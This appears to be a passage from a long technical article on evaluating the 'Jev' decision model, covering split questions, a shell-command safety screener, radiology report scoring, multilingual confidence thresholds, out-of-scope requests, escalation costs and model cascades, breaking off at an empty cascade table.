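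Tech Trenches doesn't report how many dangerous commands the program missed, before or after the split. This is the most important gap, because a program can reduce its false alarms just by blocking less. In the example with five checks, requiring two flags instead of one had a similar effect on false alarms, but it let more harmful commands through and didn't improve any of the answers.

Knowing how the engineer combined the answers would help to explain the result. Suppose the engineer used five independent checks and blocked a command whenever any of them flagged it. To block only 1.8% of harmless commands overall, each check could flag only about 0.4% of them, so the narrow questions would have to be far more precise than the broad one. If the rule required several flags, the questions could be much less precise, but the system might have missed more harmful commands.

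Even if the program caught every dangerous command in the test, it might still miss others. If 55 of the 130 commands are harmless, 75 are dangerous, and catching all 75 would show with 95% confidence only that the program misses at most 3.9% of dangerous commands. If 110 are harmless, 20 are dangerous, and the limit rises to 13.9%.

### The jump on SkillRetBench

Recall@1 normally means the share of the relevant items that a system ranks first. If a task needs two skills, only one of them can rank first, so recall@1 can't exceed 50%. A score of 81% on tasks that combine several skills must therefore be based on another definition. It could be the share of tasks for which the top result was one of the needed skills, or the engineer could have divided each task and scored the parts separately. In the second case, the restructured version may have been given an easier test than the original.

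The starting score of 9% may be so low because a single Choice question was the wrong form for the task. Several correct skills would compete with each other in a Choice question, but not in separate yes-or-no questions. If that explains the low score, most of the 72-point gain came from fixing a poor question. The result is still useful to a developer, but it doesn't mean that splitting a reasonable question would improve accuracy by a similar amount.

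Splitting compound questions can produce large gains in other models too. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* describes a method for answer options joined by "and", "or" or "neither/nor". The model scores each part separately, and a fixed procedure combines the scores according to the option's logic. Macro-F1 rose from 48.3 to 77.0 on one test set and from 47.0 to 75.6 on another. The largest gains came on "neither/nor", where a model given the undivided question must handle two negations at once.

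### Model, questions and code

Tech Trenches attributes the gains to Jev, the split and the code together, because the engineer didn't try the same questions on a conventional classifier or a general language model. A cheaper model might also have reached 1.8%, or a better one might have started at 2% and gained nothing from the split. The result therefore supports using the whole arrangement to screen those 130 commands, but it doesn't show that Jev screens them better than another model would.

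Vercel, which hosts web applications, compared two models on command safety. One of its engineers told TechCrunch that Jev answered 5 to 18 times faster than the OpenAI model it replaced, and more accurately. Vercel did not publish its accuracy measure or test set, so nobody else can check the accuracy claim.

Narrow questions also usually come with more detailed criteria than a broad one, and the added detail could account for the gain. *Rethinking Atomic Decomposition for LLM Judges* separates the two effects by comparing a judge that divides an answer into claims with one that assesses the whole answer using the same inputs and similarly detailed criteria. The handwritten checks in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* showed that a single question with good criteria can work just as well as split questions.

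### Revising questions on the test items

Developers normally test narrow questions and reword them after looking at the mistakes. This is good practice, but the final questions then need to be tested on different items. Tech Trenches doesn't state whether the engineer revised the questions or the code using the same 130 commands that produced the score, so 1.8% may be too optimistic.

The effect could be large in a set this small. Suppose every version of the questions would block 6% of harmless commands in the long run. Any one version would then have a 15% chance of blocking no more than one of the 55 harmless commands in the set. If the engineer tried ten versions and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would do this well is about 80%. In practice the versions would share many errors, which would make the effect smaller.

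Tech Trenches also describes a program that used Jev to decide which tools an AI agent should see. The first version removed tools that the agent needed later in the task. After a revision, the program chose an acceptable tool in all 39 clear cases of the same test. Its developers acknowledge that this was tuning on repeated development cases, so the 39 successes don't establish an error rate for new tasks.

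For *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 131 short test cases about negation, uncertainty and medical details, and Jev answered 125 as expected. After looking at the errors, they corrected three labels and simplified one claim, which raised the score to 129. The corrections followed their written criteria, and they report both scores. They also tried nine ways of weighting the answers when evaluating whole reports. The best improved agreement with experts by 0.053 on one dataset but by only 0.010 on another. They kept the original weights for their main results.

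### The same split for two models

Huang and colleagues also made the comparison missing from the shell test. They wanted to measure how well AI-generated radiology reports agree with physicians' reports. A local language model, Qwen3.5-9B, first split both reports into single findings. Jev then judged each finding against the entire other report and gave probabilities that the report supported it, contradicted it or didn't address it.

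A formula combines these probabilities into an estimated number of discrepancies:

$$E=\sum_{\text{generated findings}}\bigl(p_{\text{contradicted}}+p_{\text{not addressed}}\bigr)+\sum_{\text{reference findings}}p_{\text{not addressed}}.$$

Suppose the physician reports fluid around the left lung, no collapsed lung and an enlarged heart, while the generated report mentions only that there is no fluid and no collapsed lung. If Jev is certain and correct, wrongly denying the fluid adds 1 and omitting the enlarged heart adds 1, for a score of 2. The formula doesn't count the contradiction about the fluid again when it checks the physician's findings.

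For comparison, Huang and colleagues gave the same findings and formula to an open DeBERTa model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. They also ran two more elaborate methods, RadFact and RadMatch, on a local 27-billion-parameter language model. The table shows Kendall's τ, which measures how well a method's ranking of the reports matches a ranking by the number of errors experts found. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship. "Significant" errors are those the experts considered clinically important.

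| Method | RadEvalX, all errors | RadEvalX, significant | RadEvalExpert subset, all errors | RadEvalExpert subset, significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, one question per finding | 0.573 | 0.346 | 0.322 | 0.259 |
| Jev, seven questions per finding | 0.582 | 0.343 | 0.320 | 0.258 |
| Open DeBERTa model | 0.337 | 0.162 | 0.294 | 0.230 |
| RadFact | 0.477 | 0.398 | 0.151 | 0.186 |
| RadMatch | 0.580 | 0.491 | 0.453 | 0.485 |

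RadEvalX has 100 pairs of reports. RadEvalExpert has 624, of which 200 are in the subset. Jev's advantage over DeBERTa for all errors is 0.236 on RadEvalX (95% confidence interval 0.131 to 0.345) and 0.075 on the full RadEvalExpert set (0.043 to 0.106). Both models received the same split, so the split can't explain these differences. DeBERTa's 512-token input limit may explain some of them, because it could have truncated long reports.

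RadMatch, the local pipeline, did better than Jev on clinically significant errors, leading by 0.145 in RadEvalX and by 0.226 in the RadEvalExpert subset. The two were level when all errors in RadEvalX were counted. RadMatch's default random sampling may have lowered its scores, since turning it off on 50 pairs raised its average agreement for all errors from 0.400 to 0.468. The two methods differ in their models, how they match findings and how they score, so, as with the shell result, the comparison does not show which difference produced the lead. A hospital choosing between the methods can still use the comparison, because it would adopt the whole method either way.

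### How much the split and the formula contributed

Longer reports contain more findings and offer more opportunities for errors, so an evaluator can agree with the experts to some extent just by counting findings. To measure this, Huang and colleagues also ranked reports by their number of findings alone. This ranking scored 0.288 on RadEvalX and 0.261 on the full RadEvalExpert set, where Jev scored 0.398. Some of Jev's score may therefore reflect the number of findings rather than skill at checking them.

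In one comparison, the formula for combining answers had a larger effect than the choice of model. On the RadEvalExpert subset, Huang and colleagues replaced the sum of discrepancies with a score for the proportion of content on which the two reports agree. With seven questions, Jev's agreement with the experts fell from 0.320 to 0.111, and DeBERTa's fell from 0.294 to 0.082. The gap between the models was about 0.03 with either formula, while changing the formula lowered each model's agreement by about 0.21. On RadEvalX, the same change lowered Jev's agreement only from 0.582 to 0.561. Developers who report a gain from splitting questions therefore need to publish their formula and test alternatives on development data.

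Asking more questions about each finding brought no clear benefit. The seven-question version added questions about negation, uncertainty, the type of error and its clinical significance, but agreement hardly changed, and the single-question version used 43% to 45% fewer input tokens. This is weaker evidence against extra questions than it seems, because the default formula leaves out the answers about error type and significance and uses the negation answers only for occasional corrections. Jev also answers each question in a request independently, as AI Engineer describes, so the support probabilities should be almost the same in both versions.

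When Huang and colleagues did use the significance answers to weight the discrepancies, agreement on significant errors in RadEvalX rose from 0.343 to 0.396, though the gain could be chance, and agreement on all errors fell by 0.129.

Dividing the reports more finely made little difference either. Agreement was about 0.015 lower on both datasets with whole sentences than with single findings, and the confidence intervals include zero. No variant asked Jev to compare two whole reports in one question, so the study shows that Jev judges the parts better than DeBERTa does, but it doesn't show whether splitting the reports improved Jev's judgement.

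The probabilities for the parts also need checking before a program relies on them. In a separate test on 19,513 report sentences, some with deliberately inserted errors, Jev gave 12,377 sentences a probability of error below 10%. Those probabilities averaged 0.4%, but 16.7% of the sentences contained an error. Many of the errors were probably typing mistakes or repetitions, which don't affect whether a finding is supported. Even if all 1,638 edits of this kind were in this group, excluding them would leave a factual error in about 4% of the remaining sentences, ten times Jev's average.

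### One question or a tailored split

Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho acknowledge that they asked Jev one question per item and did not optimise their prompts, although TypeSafe recommends breaking complex tasks into parts. Jev's accuracy on DiagnosisArena's diagnostic cases was low, but a careful customer might therefore get better results, especially because a difficult diagnosis usually takes several steps of inference, a known weakness of Jev.

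The single question is still a fair test of how Jev performs without further work, since GPT-6 Sol didn't get an optimised prompt either. Someone also has to split the question well, and for a diagnosis that person needs medical knowledge. If a doctor writes narrow questions about a rash, a fever and a recent journey, and code turns the answers into a diagnosis, the doctor has done part of the reasoning that the test was meant to measure. The resulting system could be valuable, but a comparison with GPT-6 Sol would have to give that model the doctor's questions too and include the doctor's time in the cost.

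Adapting only one of the compared models can reverse a ranking. According to its developers, this-that-model-1.0 improved from 0.409 to 0.844 on their benchmark after retraining on the kinds of decision it tests. Jev scored 0.803 on the same 2,250 questions without such training. Retraining is a bigger change than rewriting questions, but doing either for only one model makes the comparison one-sided. In the developers' map test, splitting questions helped every capable system, which is another reason not to credit a gain from splitting to one model.

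Splitting questions may help stronger models less. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, tested direct and split questions on models of different sizes, which had to answer from memory. Splitting improved accuracy less in the most capable models. If the same is true of decisions about a supplied text, splitting the questions for both Jev and GPT-6 Sol might narrow the gap in accuracy between them. Neither the shell test nor the medical study can show whether it does.

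### A test that would settle it

Every model should answer the same items unsplit and with the same split. A third version should put all the detailed criteria into one question. The table shows invented accuracies for two models.

| Model | One short question | One question with detailed criteria | Split questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 80% | 88% | 91% |
| General language model | 90% | 92% | 92% |

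With one short question, Jev scores 10 points below the other model. Splitting the question only for Jev makes it appear one point ahead, but when both models get the split, Jev is one point behind. Splitting raises Jev's accuracy by 11 points and the other model's by 2, though 8 of Jev's 11 points come from the detailed criteria. Most published comparisons report only one or two of these six cells, so people with different views of Jev can each find a result that supports them.

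A shared split may still suit one model better than another, so evaluators can add a second round in which each model gets its own questions, provided each team has the same number of attempts and the same development data. The first round compares the models on the same questions, and the second shows the best system that a given amount of work can produce. If labelled examples exist, a trained classifier belongs in both rounds. It can answer the broad question directly, or a separate classifier can answer each narrow question if the parts are labelled. Among 17 earlier evaluations, Rafe and Das found none that fully compared several hosted and open decision models and also scored a trained classifier on the same items.

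The evaluators should write and revise everything on development data, including the wording, the combination rule and the thresholds, then freeze it before they run the test items. Deußer and colleagues also froze their questions, using one fixed template per dataset. In a set like the shell commands, near-copies of a command must all be in the same portion of the data, or the test will contain items the developer has effectively seen. Someone other than the author of the questions should write and label the test commands.

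The way the program sends the questions should also stay the same. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that Jev-style models may read all the questions in a request as one shared text, so one question could influence the answer to another. It proposes sending the questions separately and together, then measuring how many decisions change and how far the probabilities move. Without this check, part of a difference in results between one question and five could come from how the program grouped them into requests.

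Evaluators should report results for the final decision. For shell commands, these are the share of harmless commands blocked and the share of dangerous ones missed, both with counts and confidence intervals. To claim that the program misses at most 1% of dangerous commands, evaluators need a test in which it catches all of at least 299 dangerous commands, four times as many as the 130-command set can contain. They should also report the cost of the entire process. Huang and colleagues put the cost of Jev's judgements at less than three cents per hundred pairs of reports, but that excludes the local model that divided the reports into findings.

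Evaluators should also report coverage at a fixed error rate, because splitting a question can be useful even if accuracy stays the same. Madhwal and colleagues found that disagreement between the direct and split answers was a good indicator of possible errors, even in models that gained little accuracy from splitting. A program could accept a command as harmless only when the answers to the broad and narrow questions agree, and send the rest to a person. Evaluators can test this rule without further calls to the model if they keep both sets of answers for every item.

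## Other languages and questions without a correct option

An average over a test set can hide requests that a program handles much worse than the rest. On Belebele, a reading test in 122 language varieties, Deußer and colleagues measured an overall accuracy of 86.7% and a calibration error of 0.015 for Jev. Jev got 97.2% of the questions right in English but 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde, where guessing would give 25%. Each variety has 900 questions, less than 1% of the set. Even if Jev had answered every Fulfulde question with a confidence of 0.9, that would have added at most 0.004 to the pooled calibration error.

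Jev's median accuracy over the 122 varieties was 91.1%, and it fell below 70% in ten of them. On SIB-200, where the model picks one of seven topics, accuracy ranged from about 92% in the best languages to 19.6% for Santali in the Ol Chiki script. On AfriXNLI, where guessing would give 33%, accuracy was 90.5% in English, 82.7% in French and between 33.8% and 70.3% in 16 African languages. Languages that were weak on Belebele tended to be weak on SIB-200 too, with a rank correlation of 0.69. Deußer and colleagues conclude that the language, not the task, causes the loss. However, Belebele and SIB-200 use sentences from the same translated collection, so poor translations could lower both scores.

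### One threshold in 51 languages

*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how many requests a program would accept in each language, which accuracy alone does not show. It tested three decision models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Microsoft-Decision-1 and Perplexity Decider. It did not test Jev. The main data come from MASSIVE, a set of requests to a virtual assistant, written in English and translated into 50 other languages. Each model sorted the same 1,000 requests in all 51 languages into 59 intents. The question and the options stayed in English, as they would if a developer wrote them once for all users. The confidence threshold for accepting an answer was 0.9.

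In one request from an earlier part of the study, a user asks Siri for the time. Luna picked the right intent in English, Swahili and Javanese, with confidences of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30. A program with a confidence threshold of 0.9 would answer the English speaker and pass the other two requests to a person.

The table shows the results for the 1,000 requests. The averages over the other 50 languages are calculated from the published figures for each language.

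| | GPT-6 Luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, English | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Accuracy, lowest language | 60% | 58% | 69% |
| Coverage, English | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Coverage, average of the other 50 | 48% | 61% | 67% |
| Coverage, lowest language | 27% (Javanese) | 33% (Tamil) | 48% (Welsh) |
| Selective risk, English | 5.1% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Selective risk, highest language | 8.1% (Javanese) | 7.0% (Albanian) | 8.2% (Albanian) |

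All three models had their highest coverage in English. Selective risk varied much less across languages, so speakers of other languages mainly get less automation on this task rather than many more wrong answers.

Some difference in coverage is to be expected. If a model makes more errors in Swahili than in English, good calibration requires lower confidence in Swahili. Yao and colleagues therefore also compared only those requests that the model got right in both languages. Let $B_L$ be the set of requests it got right in both English and language $L$, and let $H$ be 1 if the program accepts the answer and 0 if it escalates it. The gap for that language is

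$$d_L=\frac{1}{|B_L|}\sum_{u\in B_L}\bigl(H_{\text{en}}(u)-H_L(u)\bigr).$$

Across the 50 languages, the gap averaged 11.2 percentage points for Luna, 11.7 for Microsoft's model and 8.6 for Perplexity's. For Luna, it ranged from 2 points in Japanese to 37 in Javanese. Yao and colleagues also recalculated coverage as if each model got 75% of the answers right in every language. English still led by 7 to 9 points on average, so lower accuracy explains only part of the gap.

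Expected calibration error (ECE) did not reveal the problem in Luna. Its error in each language was within 0.018 of its error in English, while coverage was up to 32 points lower. ECE compares confidence with accuracy within one language, so it can be equally low in two languages even if the model is much less often sure of itself in one of them. A more useful figure for a company is the share of all requests that the model gets right but the program escalates anyway:

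$$\text{accuracy}-\text{coverage}\times(1-\text{selective risk}).$$

For Luna this is 0.78 − 0.59 × 0.949 = 0.22 in English and 0.32 in Swahili.

Translated requests can sound unnatural, which might lower a model's confidence. To check this, Yao and colleagues used 622 requests that speakers of 16 African languages wrote in those languages and people then translated into English. Although English was now the translation, the models' coverage was still 25 to 33 points higher in English on requests they got right in both versions. Each language had at most 40 requests, so this result applies to the languages as a group, not to any single one.

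### How a threshold can widen a gap

Yao and colleagues cite Jones and colleagues (2021), who showed in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that escalating uncertain answers can make differences between groups larger. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions in each of two languages, and a program applies one threshold to all of them:

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
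| All answers | 1,000, of which 100 wrong (10%) | 1,000, of which 200 wrong (20%) |
| Accepted answers | 800, of which 8 wrong (1%) | 250, of which 40 wrong (16%) |

Across both languages combined, the error rate falls from 15% to 4.6%, which meets a 5% target. But the gap between the two languages' error rates grows from 10 percentage points to 15. In English, the threshold removes 92% of the errors and only 12% of the right answers. In Swahili, it removes 80% of the errors but also 74% of the right answers, so the accepted answers are hardly more accurate than the rejected ones. The pooled error rate doesn't show that Swahili speakers get fewer automated answers than English speakers, or that a larger share of those answers are wrong.

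On MASSIVE, by contrast, the threshold narrowed the gap in error rates between languages. Luna's error rate was 22% in English and 36% in Javanese before the threshold, and 5.1% and 8.1% among the accepted answers. The outcome was worse on XNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Luna's error rate fell from 18% to 11% in English and from 36% to 29% in Urdu, so the gap stayed at 18 points. The program also accepted fewer answers in Urdu (47%) than in English (68%). A company therefore can't assume that a threshold that protects users on one task will do so on another.

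Jev may have a similar weakness. According to Yao and colleagues, Fadli and colleagues (2026) found that Jev's calibration error was no larger in Indonesian regional languages than in Indonesian, but its area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) was worse. AURC also gets worse when accuracy falls, so this result alone does not show that Jev's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well in those languages.

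### Separate thresholds, recalibration and translation

The obvious remedy is a separate threshold for each language. Yao and colleagues set each threshold to give a selective risk of 5% on half of the requests, applied it to the other half, and repeated this with 200 random splits. They also translated the requests into English with GPT-5.4 mini, a small general model, and reran both analyses. The table shows English's advantage over the average of the other languages, in percentage points.

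| | GPT-6 Luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.9, requests right in both languages | 11.2 | 11.7 | 8.6 |
| The same, after translation | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Separate thresholds for 5% risk, all requests | 17.3 | 18.0 | 18.9 |
| The same, after translation | 13.7 | 6.7 | 10.8 |

Separate thresholds increased English's lead in coverage. Measured over all requests, the lead was about 11 points for Luna and Perplexity's model and 14 for Microsoft's with the common threshold of 0.9, and 17 to 19 points with separate thresholds. For the Microsoft and Perplexity models, the error rate in English had been below 5%, so English could use a looser threshold, which raised its coverage by six to nine points. The other languages gained only one or two points on average. For Luna, the other languages needed stricter thresholds and lost about eight points. Separate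 thresholds bring the error rates closer together, but each language's coverage is still limited by its confidence scores.

They also need labelled examples in every language. A threshold chosen this way has no safety margin, so in about half of the cases its error rate was above 5% on the half of the requests not used to choose it. Guaranteeing the error rate requires more labels. With 300 per language, or 15,300 for 51 languages, fixed-sequence testing found a guaranteed threshold in 63% of cases for Microsoft's model, 55% for Perplexity's and 11% for Luna. Even with 500 per language, guaranteed coverage for Perplexity's model was 78% in English and averaged 46% in the other languages.

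Yao and colleagues did not test recalibrating confidence separately for each language. Recalibration that keeps the answers in the same order of confidence gives the same coverage at 5% risk as a separate threshold for each language, and both methods need labels in each language. With recalibration, however, a confidence of 0.9 means about the same accuracy in every language, so a company can use one threshold for all of them and change it when its costs change.

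Translation nearly removed the gap at a threshold of 0.9 and needed no labels. The MASSIVE requests were originally in English, so translating them back might have restored the original wording. This happened for 18.4% of them, but the gap shrank by almost as much when Yao and colleagues left those out. At 5% risk, translation clearly helped with Microsoft's and Perplexity's models, while the change for Luna could be due to chance. After translation, Khmer had the lowest coverage with all three models, at 45% to 60%.

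Translation requires an extra call to a text-generating model for every request that isn't in English. It can also introduce errors that the decision model cannot detect, since a mistranslated request may be clear and get a confident answer. With Perplexity's model, the selective risk in Swahili rose from 4.0% to 6.1% as coverage rose from 48% to 76%. A company that translates requests should therefore recheck the error rate in each language.

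Translating the question and the options instead of the request did not work. In a smaller test with 150 requests per language, it raised Luna's gap from 8.3 to 18.1 points and changed the other two models' gaps by less than three points. Luna's coverage in Japanese fell from 56% to 27%, although its accuracy stayed at 84%.

Equal coverage is not enough as a goal either. A conventional classifier trained on MASSIVE's training set in every language had a coverage gap of only 1.8 points, but up to 13.9% of the answers it accepted in a language were wrong. On XNLI, the multilingual version of Laya accepted 71% to 83% of answers in each language, but in some languages about a third of these were wrong.

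### When every option is wrong

An average can also hide requests that have no right answer on the list. Suppose a help desk's list contains only billing, technical and account, and somebody writes to apply for a job. The model must still choose a team, and its probabilities must still add up to 1. The formula that converts scores into probabilities uses only the differences between scores, so scores of 11, 7 and 7 give the first option a probability of 0.96, and so do scores of 1, −3 and −3. If low scores mean that an option fits badly, that information is lost in the conversion. A confidence of 0.96 in billing then means only that billing fits much better than the other teams, and it may still fit badly.

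Developers can add an option for such cases, but the model may not use it. MetaMedQA, the set of medical examination questions, offers "I don't know or cannot answer" on every question, and this is the correct choice for 162 of them. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho found that Jev chose it for 17 of these (10.5%) and GPT-6 Sol for 8.6%. On the other 145, Jev chose an ordinary medical answer 104 times and "None of the above" 41 times. Jev was right 17 of the 18 times it answered "I don't know".

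One hundred of these questions are about an organ that does not exist. Jev gave an ordinary answer to 52 of them, chose "None of the above" for 38 and "I don't know" for 10. "None of the above" is marked wrong here, which is strict, because a program could escalate the question after either of the last two answers. If both are accepted, Jev caught 48 of the 100, and 58 of all 162.

Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho did not test whether low confidence would have caught the rest, but their other results give a partial answer. Jev answered 145 of the 162 questions wrongly. Over the whole of MetaMedQA, it gave only 48 wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.9, so a program that escalated answers below that threshold would have escalated at least 97 of the 145. GPT-6 Sol answered 148 of the 162 questions wrongly. Over the whole of MetaMedQA, it gave only 57 wrong answers with a confidence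 below 0.9, so the same program would have accepted at least 91 of the 148. The difference is largely due to the models' different confidence scales. If the program used a stricter threshold for GPT-6 Sol, to lower its coverage to Jev's, it would have escalated at least 106 of the 148.

### Requests outside the list

Jev used an explicit option far more often on CLINC-150, the set of requests to a virtual assistant. Deußer and colleagues added an out-of-scope option to the 150 intents, and Jev chose it for 77.6% of the requests that fitted none of them. When Jev chose that option, it was right 94.1% of the time.

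The second figure depends on how common out-of-scope requests are. They made up about 1,000 of the 5,500 test requests. Jev caught about 776 of them and wrongly rejected about 49 of the other 4,500, or 1.1%. If only 2% of a company's requests were out of scope, then at the same rates Jev would catch about 155 of the 200 in every 10,000 requests and wrongly reject about 107 of the other 9,800, so only 59% of its rejections would be right.

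Rafe and Das compared an explicit option with confidence alone on a smaller sample of 600 ordinary requests and 200 out-of-scope ones. Without the option, Jev's confidence separated the two groups well, with an AUROC of 0.921. They then applied a threshold that kept the error rate on ordinary requests near 5%.

| Model | AUROC | Ordinary requests accepted | Out-of-scope requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
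| Jev 1.13 | 0.921 | 92% | 31.0% |
| Kev-9B | 0.933 | 61% | 1.5% |
| Nimble-9B | 0.923 | 66% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, by likelihood | 0.932 | 87% | 16.5% |

The AUROCs are almost equal, but the share of out-of-scope requests that got through ranges from 1.5% to 31%. Jev makes few errors on ordinary requests, so a loose threshold meets the 5% target, but it also lets through many out-of-scope requests, for which any intent Jev picks is wrong. In this sample, the program would accept about 552 ordinary requests, with 28 errors, and 62 out-of-scope ones, for an overall error rate of about 15%. A threshold chosen only on requests that have a right answer may therefore miss the 5% target when out-of-scope requests are included.

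When given an explicit option for out-of-scope requests, Jev chose it for 58.5% of them and for 0.3% of the ordinary requests. Combining the option with a threshold chosen by the same rule reduced the share of out-of-scope requests accepted to 19.5%, from 31% with the threshold alone, while coverage of ordinary requests stayed at about 92%. Jev used the option less often here than in the test by Deußer and colleagues, but the two studies used different requests and option names, so the cause is unclear. Use of the option varied even more among other models. Qwen3.6-27B chose it for 86% of the out-of-scope requests when its answers were picked by likelihood, while several small decision models chose it for at most 16.5%.

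### What low confidence can replace

Porcedda argues that Jev has something like an unspoken "I don't know". This is the missing "uncertain" state behind his correction of Jev's Choice answers on Sys1Cal-v1, his set of problems with known probabilities. With $T$ as the probability of true and $U$ as that of uncertain, his formula is

$$P_{\text{Choice}}(\text{true})=\frac{T}{1-U},\qquad U\approx T^{0.53}(1-T)^{1.01}.$$

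He takes $T$ from Jev's Score answers. In his example, Jev returns a Choice probability of 0.632 for "true", which the formula turns into 0.400 for true, 0.367 for uncertain and 0.233 for false. Suppose a wrong decision carries a loss of 100 and escalation a loss of 45. With the original 0.632, acting as if the statement were true looks best, with an expected loss of 36.8. With the corrected 0.400, acting as if it were false looks best, with an expected loss of 40. But if the uncertain 0.367 could belong to either true or false, both actions could have an expected loss of 60 or more, so escalation is the safest choice.

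Porcedda measures agreement as one minus the gap between an estimate and the true probability. Median agreement is 0.903 for the corrected single probability and 0.978 for the version with three parts, but the three-part version is scored as perfect whenever the true probability lies between $T$ and $T+U$, a range that is 0.29 wide on average. He never offered Jev an "uncertain" option and inferred the "I don't know" from a curve. His problems also differ from the unanswerable medical questions because they contain everything needed to work out the probability, so a complete answer would be a number such as "40%" rather than "I don't know".

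When the list has no such option, a system can still send low-confidence requests to a person, as it would have done with most of the MetaMedQA questions that Jev got wrong in this way. How well this works depends partly on the length of the list, because the highest of $K$ probabilities is always at least $1/K$. When nothing fits, a model can lower its confidence to about 0.007 with 150 options, but only to 0.5 with two. Its chance of being right is zero in both cases, so no set of probabilities over the list can be calibrated for such questions.

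Low confidence also doesn't show why the model is unsure. A confidence of 0.5 could mean that either of two teams can handle a ticket, that the customer left out a necessary detail, or that no team on the list handles the problem. The first ticket can go to either team, the second requires asking the customer for the detail, and the third may require a new category. An explicit option can separate these cases if the model uses it.

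How often a model chooses "I don't know" when no option is correct can depend on its instructions. Neither Jev nor GPT-6 Sol had been told that some of the medical questions had no answer. In earlier work that Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho cite, GPT-4o chose "I don't know" for 3.7% of such questions without this warning and for between 44% and 52% with it. They suggest giving Jev a similar warning, or asking it separately whether the text contains enough information to answer, but tested neither.

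## What happens to escalated answers: costs and second models

When a program escalates an answer, a person or another model has to answer the question again, which costs money. Whether escalation is worthwhile depends on the cost of an error, the cost of a review and how often the reviewer answers escalated questions correctly.

### The cost rule

The rule that Estienne and colleagues use to set a threshold from costs goes back to Chow's 1970 work. If an accepted error costs $W$, a review costs $L$ and the reviewer is always right, the rule is to escalate an answer with probability $p$ of being right when

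$$(1-p)\,W>L,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p<1-\frac{L}{W}.$$

If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. At that threshold, accepting an answer costs the same as reviewing it. Suppose an error costs $4 and a review costs $1. Accepting 100 answers with a probability of 0.75 leads to 25 errors, which cost $100, and reviewing all 100 also costs $100.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that with this threshold, a constant bias in the probabilities raises the expected cost, and a larger bias raises it more. If a model overstates every probability by 0.15, a threshold of 0.75 accepts answers that are right only 60% of the time.

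A real model's bias usually varies with its confidence. Here is an invented model with 1,000 answers, again with $4 errors and $1 reviews:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Cost of accepting all | Cost of reviewing all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 480 | $80 | $500 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 180 | $480 | $300 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 100 | $400 | $200 |

With a threshold of 0.75, the first two groups are accepted and the third is reviewed, for a total cost of $760. But answers with a stated confidence of 0.80 are right only 60% of the time, so accepting them is a mistake. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lowers the total to $580. An owner with labelled examples can calculate the total cost at several thresholds and pick the cheapest.

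The new threshold is right only for these costs. If the cost of an error changes to $2, accepting the middle group costs $240 and reviewing it costs $300, so the owner has to fit the threshold again. Recalibration would instead change the group's confidence from 0.80 to 0.60, and the cost rule would then work for any prices.

### Generative models that choose when to escalate

With a decision model, the threshold for escalating an answer is a visible number in ordinary code. An agent built on a generative model often has to decide for itself whether to act or ask a person, and its threshold is hidden. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured that hidden threshold in eight generative models from four families.

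The models predicted recorded human decisions: whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd workers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user rated higher. Each case came with a hint about how accurate a simple rule was, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The model made a prediction and then, in a second turn, chose whether to act on it or escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju compared these choices across hints with different accuracies to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

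This implicit threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, 81% for Qwen3.5-397B and 91% for GPT-5-nano. Extending a straight line through the results put it above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, which tended to escalate more than half of the cases even when the hint indicated very high accuracy. Size did not predict the threshold, which was higher for the larger Qwen model than for the smaller one, but lower for GPT-5-mini than for the smaller GPT-5-nano.

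Without the hint, a model's escalation rate depends on its estimate of its own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred this estimate by finding the hinted accuracy that had produced the same escalation rate. The estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while the models' actual average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's overall estimate of 80% was close to its accuracy of 78% only because large errors cancelled out. Its estimate was 38 points too low for one group of loan cases and 27 points too high for one group of Wikipedia comments. The method is indirect, since the models never stated an accuracy and removing the hint could affect their choices in other ways.

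The next table shows how often two of the models made the cheaper choice when an error cost four times as much as an escalation.

| Change to the request | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| State the cost of an error | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Allow more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training Qwen3.5-9B on worked cost calculations gave even better results. The model made the right choice at least 98% of the time, even on the film ratings, which were not in its training data. But the hint included the model's accuracy, so the model only had to do the arithmetic. The training had taught it the cost rule but not how to estimate its own accuracy. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time at the four-to-one cost ratio.

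### When a second model helps

A *cascade* sends the first model's doubtful questions to a second model, whose answer is final. Rafe and Das give an identity for its accuracy. Let $A_1$ be the first model's accuracy on all questions, $e$ the share it escalates, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ the two models' accuracies on the escalated questions alone. Then

$$A_{\text{cascade}}=A_1+e\,(a_2-a_1).$$

The second model's accuracy on the questions the first model keeps has no effect on the result. Suppose the first model answers 1,000 questions and gets 750 right. It keeps 700 of its answers, of which 600 are right, and escalates the other 300, of which 150 are right. The table shows three possible second models with the same overall accuracy.

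| Second model | Right on the 700 kept | Right on the 300 escalated | Accuracy alone | Accuracy of the cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
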